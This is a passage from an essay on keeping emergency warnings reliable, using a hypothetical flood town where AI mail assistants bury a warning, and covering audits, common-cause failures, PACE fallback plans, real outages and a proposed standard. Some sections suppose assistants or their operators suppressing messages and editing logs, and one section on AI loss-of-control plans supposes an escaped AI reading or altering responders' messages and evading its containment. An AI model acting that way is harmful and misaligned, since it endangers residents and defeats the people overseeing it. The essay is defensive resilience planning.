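In a read-back, the receiver repeats the instruction in their own words and the sender confirms it. An accident at Tenerife in 1977 showed why repeating the meaning matters. An airline captain radioed that he was "now at takeoff", meaning that his aircraft had begun to roll. The controller thought it was waiting at the takeoff position. The rest of their exchange didn't clear up the misunderstanding, and the aircraft hit another on the runway, killing 583 people. In the flood town, a useful reply from the clerk would be "I'm telling Mill Lane to leave before dark", rather than just "received". If an assistant wrote the reply, the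 officer wouldn't learn whether the clerk had understood. The officer could confirm read-backs from ten clerks, but not from every household.

Comparing a summary with the original works best if the sender does it. Abbaschian argues that finding a misunderstanding nobody has noticed requires a record of the exchange and an independent standard of what the sender meant. The flood officer already has both. If the county had kept a few phones running the common assistants, the officer could have checked them by a quarter past four and might have found the warning among the newsletters, well over three hours before the water was due. Those phones would show a mistake that an assistant makes for everyone, but not how it treats each resident's mail.

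The county's log already listed every warning as delivered, so counting deliveries wouldn't show whether an assistant had suppressed any. Counting how many people opened the email would be more useful, but openings vary from day to day. Suppose 600 of 1,000 residents normally open an official email within an hour, give or take 50. If an assistant suppressed 10% of the copies, about 540 people would open it, which could happen on an ordinary day. If it suppressed 30%, only about 420 would, and somebody should notice the drop.

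The county could learn more by comparing people who use different assistants, because the weather and the time of day affect them all. A single total can hide a failure that affects only some people, as it did at Optus. To protect privacy, the companies could publish totals for each assistant instead of telling the county who opened what. The county would then have to trust each company's figures, even though that company might be suppressing the messages.

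Volunteers could avoid that dependence by knocking on 45 doors chosen at random and asking whether people had seen the warning. If 70% of households normally notice such a warning and only 50% had noticed this one, the visits would have about an 80% chance of revealing the drop. Three volunteers could finish in half an hour if each visit took two minutes, including the walk. An assistant couldn't predict which households they would visit, so it couldn't pass the warning on properly only to those. The volunteers would also be warning everyone they asked.

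Outside researchers can check some systems without the operator's help. Hobbs and Roberts cite GreatFire, a group that monitors which websites China blocks, which estimated in May 2016 that China was blocking 131 of 937 popular web domains. This kind of test works because a blocked website fails to load inside China. Citizen Lab found WeChat's hidden keyword rules by sending messages between its own accounts. But neither method can show how an assistant ranks mail across thousands of other people's inboxes.

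To find that out, auditors would need logs of which messages arrived, what the assistant displayed, and which model and settings it was using. They would also need their own copy of each log as soon as the system creates it, because an operator that suppresses messages could also edit the logs. An audit would come too late to help during a flood, but it could find a fault before the next one, and the prospect of an audit might discourage an operator from interfering.

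Auditors could check how assistants handle official warnings without intruding much on anyone's privacy. The text is already public, and they could count how often an assistant displayed it prominently without learning whose phone was involved. Residents' replies are harder to check, because auditors would have to read neighbours' private messages, or rely on people who volunteered theirs, to find out whether an assistant had failed to show an offer of a van or a question about the man at number 14 prominently.

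## What would an independent channel have to be independent of?

Suppose the flood officer checks the county's test phones at a quarter past four and finds the warning among the newsletters. The obvious fallback is the local radio station, which reads county warnings on air. But the station receives those warnings by email, and its newsroom uses the same mail assistant as the rest of the town. The warning is in a folder nobody there has opened, so the presenter doesn't read it out.

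This message had to pass through an AI intermediary to reach the transmitter, even though the radio waves themselves don't pass through one. Whether a channel is independent depends on everything between the person who knows about the flood and the people who have to leave.

### What two channels can share

| Shared dependency | Channels that look separate | How one fault affects both |
|---|---|---|
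| AI model | Email and group chat | The same model drops "leave before dark" from both summaries |
| Supplier | Recorded calls and text alerts | An attack on one company stops both, as with CodeRED |
| Phone operating system | Two messaging apps | One notification setting silences both |
| Carrier | Office landline and mobile | Both use the same cable out of town |
| Cloud | County website and staff chat | One data centre fails and takes both offline |
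| Electricity | Home broadband and mobile masts | One stops at once, the other when its batteries run out |
| Login system | Email and video calls | Nobody can sign in to either |
| Staff | Text alerts and sirens | Both wait for the same supervisor's approval |

Some of these dependencies are hard to see from a contract. A county that buys lines from two phone companies may still depend on a single cable, because a circuit from one company can run through another's equipment. Sledjeski and Bristow (2025) make this point in *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment*, a paper for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. They drew on a 2024 exercise with more than 200 people from 70 organisations, which confirmed that participants often overestimated their backup plans.

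Login systems cause a similar problem. SecureWorld's *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Crisis Comms* describes an organisation whose website, support portal, email and single sign-on all depend on the system that has failed. The organisation may be unable to publish the message its customers need.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) guidance, written for operators of power, water and similar services, adds shared storage, backups, name directories and clocks to the list. Clocks matter because a wrong date can bring down a network, as happened to Telstra in July 2026.

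Dependence on a single AI supplier is newer. Pivot Point Security (2026), a consultancy, warns that many organisations' processes rely on one model from one company, which an outage or a letter from the government could remove with 90 minutes' notice. Consultancies sell help with such problems, but an emergency call centre that used one model for transcription, translation and triage would lose all three at once if that model became unavailable.

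### What one shared fault costs

Safety engineers use a simple method, the beta-factor model, to estimate how much shared faults weaken a backup. K.N. Fleming introduced it in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. Beta (β) is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a shared cause. The model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel at once and that all other failures are independent.

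If each of two channels fails with probability *p*, then:

P(both fail) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

Suppose each of two channels fails once in 100 uses. If their failures have no shared causes, both fail once in 10,000 uses. If 10% of failures are shared, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001081, or about once in 925 uses.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels both fail | Three channels all fail |
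|---|---|---|
| 0% | Once in 10,000 | Once in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | Once in 5,050 | Once in 9,900 |
| 5% | Once in 1,690 | Once in 2,000 |
| 10% | Once in 925 | Once in 999 |
| 30% | Once in 328 | Once in 333 |

At 10%, a third channel with the same shared weakness adds almost nothing. A much less reliable channel would help more if it shared no weakness with the other two. For example, if the county also used a runner who fails to deliver the message three times in ten, all three channels would fail together only about once in 3,100 uses.

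The 10% figure comes from industrial equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen report that a checklist in an international safety standard gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors and for parts such as valves. An older checklist, from Humphreys in 1987, ranges from 0.1% to 30% and gives most weight to procedures, ahead of physical separation. That weighting fits the Optus outage, where three engineers reviewed a faulty procedure and all missed the same step. Two apps on one phone could easily share more than 30% of their failures.

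Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish a root cause from a coupling factor, the shared feature that exposes several parts of a system to that cause. In the flood town, the root cause is a warning that looks like a newsletter, and the coupling factor is the same assistant in every inbox. The county can fix the root cause by rewriting its template, but it can't choose its residents' assistants, so to avoid the coupling factor it has to send the warning through a channel those assistants don't handle.

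The formula doesn't account for whether anyone notices that the first channel has failed. If people notice only half of its separate failures and otherwise never try the second channel, the message fails to get through about once in 180 uses rather than once in 925. The county would do better to send urgent warnings through both channels every time than to keep one in reserve. The formula also assumes that faults occur by chance, but an attacker who knew about the backup would try to disable it too.

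### Four ways to send one message

American emergency planners and the US Army organise their fallbacks with a method called PACE, which stands for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. The primary channel is the everyday one, and each of the others takes over when those before it have failed. In the flood town, the officer might email the street wardens, then phone them, then try handheld radio, and finally send someone on a bicycle.

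CISA's *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem* (2023) sets five tests for such a plan:

- It is feasible if there are enough working devices and trained people at both ends.
- It is acceptable if setting up a backup doesn't disrupt the emergency work itself.
- It is suitable if each backup can carry the messages people need to send.
- It is distinguishable if no backup relies on the method that has just failed.
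- It is complete if it lists every channel and says when to switch.

The fourth test rules out many informal plans. CISA gives the example of a plan that lists email, Facebook and texting, which do not work as three separate levels if they all use mobile data on the same phone.

Each step down also carries less information and takes longer. An email can include a map of the streets at risk, while a runner carries a note. If the note is unclear, asking "Which bridge?" could take another half-hour. CISA therefore recommends forms that make the sender include everything the first time. An assistant does the opposite when it shortens a message and leaves the reader to ask for the rest.

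PACE works less well when communication degrades without an obvious failure, because the plan moves to the next level only after somebody confirms that the current one has failed. In the flood town, the email log shows no fault, so the plan would stay at the primary level all evening.

### When someone may be reading the email

Guidance on cyberattacks comes closer to solving this, because it covers channels that work but may be under someone else's control. In IT Brew's *An action plan when a cyberattack takes down comms* (2023), the FBI's Bryan Vorndran describes chief executives who could not use their own mobiles to organise a recovery. Attackers had compromised the phones and bombarded them with automated calls and texts. He urges companies to arrange "out-of-band" communication, a route separate from the normal one.

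The BBC's *Cyber attack contingency plans should be put on paper, firms told* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants firms to keep their plans on paper or offline, including how teams will talk without work email. In 2026 guidance with British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand partners, CISA recommended backups such as phone trees and radios, and testing them regularly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, CISA also asks essential services to plan for a worst case in which they can't trust their phone companies, internet providers or suppliers.

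The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to treat any line from a phone company as potentially hostile and to encrypt what they send over it. It also recommends disconnecting all vital systems at the same time during a test, because disconnecting them one by one can miss a hidden dependency. A county that tested its radios while email and phones still worked might never learn that its wardens look up their radio channel in an online document.

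Two of Sledjeski and Bristow's suggestions deal with faults that nobody can see. Staff can agree to send someone to the control centre if no message arrives from it within a set number of hours. They can also agree to move sensitive conversations to another network as soon as they suspect an intruder, without waiting for proof.

### Do plans for losing control of AI require a channel without it?

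An AI system that had escaped human control might be able to read or alter the messages of the people trying to stop it. A search of published plans and proposals for such an emergency found none that requires responders to have a channel free of AI, though governments may have unpublished plans that do.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes that authorities shut down data centres and parts of the internet in serious cases, and electricity too in the worst cases. People in several countries would have to authorise and coordinate these steps while the networks they normally use were going down. Yet the framework's priorities for making society more resilient are food, medicine and power, with no mention of how responders would keep in touch.

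Gruetzemacher also raises the possibility that operators who can't be reached should shut infrastructure down by default. Under that rule, a communications fault could cause a disastrous power cut even if no AI had escaped. A separate channel would let a power station's staff check before shutting it down.

Other proposals focus on who should coordinate and when. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends escalation protocols, training exercises and ways for AI companies' employees to report concerns. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests preparing international agreements and protocols in advance. The scorecard in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates emergency plans, coordination between agencies, exercises and reviews after incidents. A government could score well on all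 of these even if its agencies coordinated through email sorted by AI.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). According to The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, the United States has no federal plan that covers what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

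The clearest statement of the principle comes from a press release for a commercial product. In Disaster Recovery Journal's *CYGNVS Launches AI Incident Command Center*, Patti Degnan of the investment firm a16z says that companies should run their response to an AI incident "out of reach of the AI itself" because the AI could otherwise evade or manipulate the response. She compares this to keeping a ransomware response away from the attackers.

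Organisations that follow the cybersecurity guidance would have part of what they need, but an out-of-band channel may still use AI. A company could move its crisis team to a separate chat service with separate logins, and that service might summarise every conversation by default.

### Eight channels compared

| Channel | What it bypasses | Reach | Replies? | Resistance to forgery | Field record |
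|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell broadcast | Assistants, apps, phone numbers | Compatible phones near a working mast | No | Good, though a fake mast can imitate it nearby | Worked in Valencia once officials used it |
| AM, FM and weather radio | Phones and internet | Tens of kilometres or more | No | Fair: a forger needs a transmitter or access to a station | Widely used in the Iberian blackout |
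| Sirens | Phones and internet | A kilometre or two, mostly outdoors | No | Poor if the control signal is unprotected | False alarm in Dallas, silence on Maui |
| Amateur radio | Phone companies and internet | Local, or thousands of kilometres on shortwave | Yes | Poor: anyone can claim a call sign | Relayed messages after Helene |
| Satellite messaging | Local masts | Almost anywhere with open sky | Yes | Depends on the account and the phone | Used after Helene |
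| Mesh apps | Phone companies and internet | Tens of metres between phones | Yes | Poor unless users check keys in person | Many downloads, little evidence of delivery |
| Priority telephone services | Congestion | Wherever the network still works | Yes | Like an ordinary call | Useful, but no guarantee in an attack |
| Face-to-face networks | Everything electronic | Walking distance | Yes | Good among people who know each other | Police knocked on doors after the CodeRED attack |

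The channels that reach a whole town quickly don't carry replies, and the ones that do either reach few people or need equipment and training. No single channel would be enough for the flood town, which needs to warn everyone and also find out who has a van.

Priority telephone services are the least independent. According to The Gazette, American emergency staff can enrol for free in two government schemes that give their calls priority on congested networks. These calls still use the ordinary network, so they would fail along with everyone else's if that network went down.

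Satellite services depend on infrastructure on the ground. Sledjeski and Bristow explain that traffic comes down to ground stations that need electricity, and mostly continues over ordinary networks. Many services also rely on cloud computing, and a regional outage can send a rush of new users to a system with little spare capacity. Sledjeski and Bristow accept satellites as a contingency channel but advise against relying on them as the last resort.

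### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. Most customers had it back by the next morning. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, recorded an immediate drop in traffic of about half in Portugal and 60% in Spain compared with the week before. Within five hours, the drop had reached about 90% in Portugal and 80% in Spain. Home broadband stopped when routers lost power, while mobile service declined over the afternoon, probably because batteries at the masts were running down.

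People gathered around battery and car radios to hear the news, and shops sold out of portable radios. Radio kept working because stations had generators and listeners needed only batteries. But many people had to buy a radio that day, and because card payments were failing, only those with cash could be sure of getting one.

The blackout also affected responders. Portugal's emergency radio network, SIRESP, was separate from the public's but also needed electricity, and it had failures. The government later began work on replacing it.

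### Hurricane Helene

Helene reached the mountains of western North Carolina on 27 September 2024. Sledjeski and Bristow report that 74% of the region's mobile phone sites stopped working, and about 90% in some counties. The state's radio network, the backup for emergency services, suffered damage and power failures, and debris kept crews from refuelling the generators at some of its towers. The network had its own masts and frequencies, but its fuel deliveries relied on the same roads everyone else used. A planner who looked only at the electronics could easily miss that.

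Amateur radio operators filled some of the gap. A relay station on Mount Mitchell kept working, and volunteers used it to pass on requests for help, news of blocked roads and enquiries about missing relatives. Some people with recent iPhones sent texts by satellite, a feature Apple had released less than two weeks earlier. These accounts show that both channels worked for some people, but not how many messages failed or how long help took to arrive.

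North Carolina has since been testing other routes. The NC 911 Board (2026) added a satellite service to the equipment that emergency call centres can order. On 11 February it sent Johnston County's 911 calls to a mobile command centre in Washington, D.C., where the county's own call-takers answered them and relayed the details back to the county for dispatch. This arrangement would let staff work elsewhere if a flood destroyed their call centre. It would help less if the whole region lost phone service, because calls still need a working network to reach Washington.

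### Mesh apps

A mesh app passes messages from phone to phone by Bluetooth, without a phone mast or the internet. Bitchat, which Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey launched in July 2025, became popular during several government restrictions. After Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms that September, one of Bitchat's developers reported that daily downloads there rose from about 3,000 to nearly 49,000 in five days. Downloads also surged in Uganda around the January 2026 election, when the government cut off the internet.

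Downloads are a weak measure of use. Nepal's internet still worked, so some people may have installed Bitchat as a precaution, and the app has no central server that could count delivered messages. During a complete shutdown, people who hadn't already installed it would have to get a copy from someone nearby.

By a rough calculation, if phones are scattered at random, such an app can spread messages across a wide area only when each phone has an average of about 4.5 others within range. With a range of 30 metres, that takes about 1,600 phones per square kilometre, all running the app. A town with 4,000 residents per square kilometre would need 40% of them to use it. If walls cut the range to 10 metres, the town would need nine times as many phones, which is more than its number of residents.

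In a packed square of one hectare, though, 16 phones would be enough. A mesh app therefore suits a protest or a crowded evacuation centre much better than a street of houses in a flood. Bitchat also limits how many times phones pass a message on, which further reduces how far the message can travel.

### A minimum standard

The following standard is an original proposal, and no agency has adopted or tested it. Each of its five parts addresses a failure that has already happened.

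1. **One public channel that carries the original words.** The flood town could use cell broadcast to wake people and local radio to repeat the full text. The officer would ring the station on a printed number and have the presenter read the warning back, so it wouldn't depend on the newsroom's inbox. A channel like this would have helped people check Grok's false statement in July 2025 that Hawaii's tsunami warning was over.

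2. **One two-way channel for responders.** Handheld radios that connect directly to each other would let the officer talk to street wardens without a phone company, a login or an assistant. In 2022, a separate route to their own equipment would probably have helped Rogers' engineers find their fault sooner.

3. **Authentication arranged beforehand.** People should know how to check who is speaking before they need to. In April 2017 somebody used a radio signal to set off all 156 of Dallas's outdoor sirens late at night, and thousands of worried residents rang 911. The city then added encryption to the system, which might have stopped the false alarm if it had been there earlier.

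4. **An agreed trigger for switching.** In the flood town, any message that tells people to leave would go out on both the normal and the separate channel at once. A warden who missed a scheduled radio check would get a visit. At Optus, a rule to make test calls after the first customer complaint at 10:13am could have ended the outage about three hours sooner. At the outage's average rate, that would have spared about 100 of the 455 callers who never got through.

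5. **Regular drills.** Rehearsing a false alarm would probably have exposed the gaps that delayed the correction of Hawaii's false missile alert. Sledjeski and Bristow recommend short weekly drills on every shift, such as calling another site by an unfamiliar method.

People could still use AI assistants to translate the warning or move it to the top of an inbox, as long as the original also reached them by a route the assistants couldn't affect.

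The standard would have done little for some victims of real disasters. A radio bulletin wouldn't have woken the people asleep in Kerr County. A trigger agreed in advance might have helped in Valencia, but only if officials had followed it.

### Would a town pay for this, and would it work?

Twenty basic handheld radios might cost a few thousand pounds, but the larger burden is people's time. If 20 wardens and staff drill for five minutes a week, that adds up to about 87 hours a year, for an emergency that may not come for decades. A poor county might reasonably prefer to spend the money on the embankment. CISA accepts that some organisations can't afford four levels, and suggests that their emergency level may be a plan for having no communication. The flood town could agree, for instance, that if the siren sounds and nobody hears anything more, everyone in the low streets walks to the school.

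Equipment that people rarely use tends to break without anyone noticing. Suppose a radio develops a hidden fault once every five years on average. If the county tests it once a year, each fault goes unnoticed for about six months, so the radio is out of order about 10% of the time. Weekly tests would cut that to about 0.2%. Drills also keep people's skills and contact lists current. In the MITRE exercise, many emergency managers and utilities weren't sure that their printed phone lists were complete, and some no longer kept any.

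Forgery is a harder problem, because simple channels often have only basic security. In 2019, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder showed that four small fake phone masts could send false emergency alerts to about 90% of the phones in a 50,000-seat stadium. Soon after the mesh app Bitchat launched, the security researcher Alex Radocea showed that an attacker could pose as one of a user's trusted contacts.

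Responders can protect themselves with simple methods. Sledjeski and Bristow suggest codebooks that staff share in advance, so that they can speak on an open radio without revealing sensitive information. Speakers could also prove who they are by including the next number from a printed list in each message, with both sides crossing out each number after use. An eavesdropper couldn't reuse a number, and a forger who guessed a four-digit number would have one chance in 10,000 of being right. Members of the public can't carry such a list, but they can compare two channels. If the siren means only "turn on the radio", a forger has to fake both the siren and the broadcast to send people the wrong way.

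Older channels can fail through human judgement too. During the fire that destroyed Lahaina, on Maui, in August 2023, officials didn't sound the island's sirens. The head of Maui's emergency agency later said that residents associated the sirens with tsunamis and might have run uphill into the fire. Even when everyone hears a signal, they need to share an understanding of what it means, and drills are one of the few ways to teach that.

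Any single channel will also miss some people. Deaf residents may not hear a siren or a radio, and satellite texting needs a recent phone. Someone who doesn't speak the local language may understand a warning only because an AI system translates it. The county can translate its standard warnings in advance and have speakers of each language check them, but it can't do this for every message during the night. The most dependable channel for the old man at number 14, who doesn't look at his phone, is a warden who has his address on a printed list and knocks on his door.
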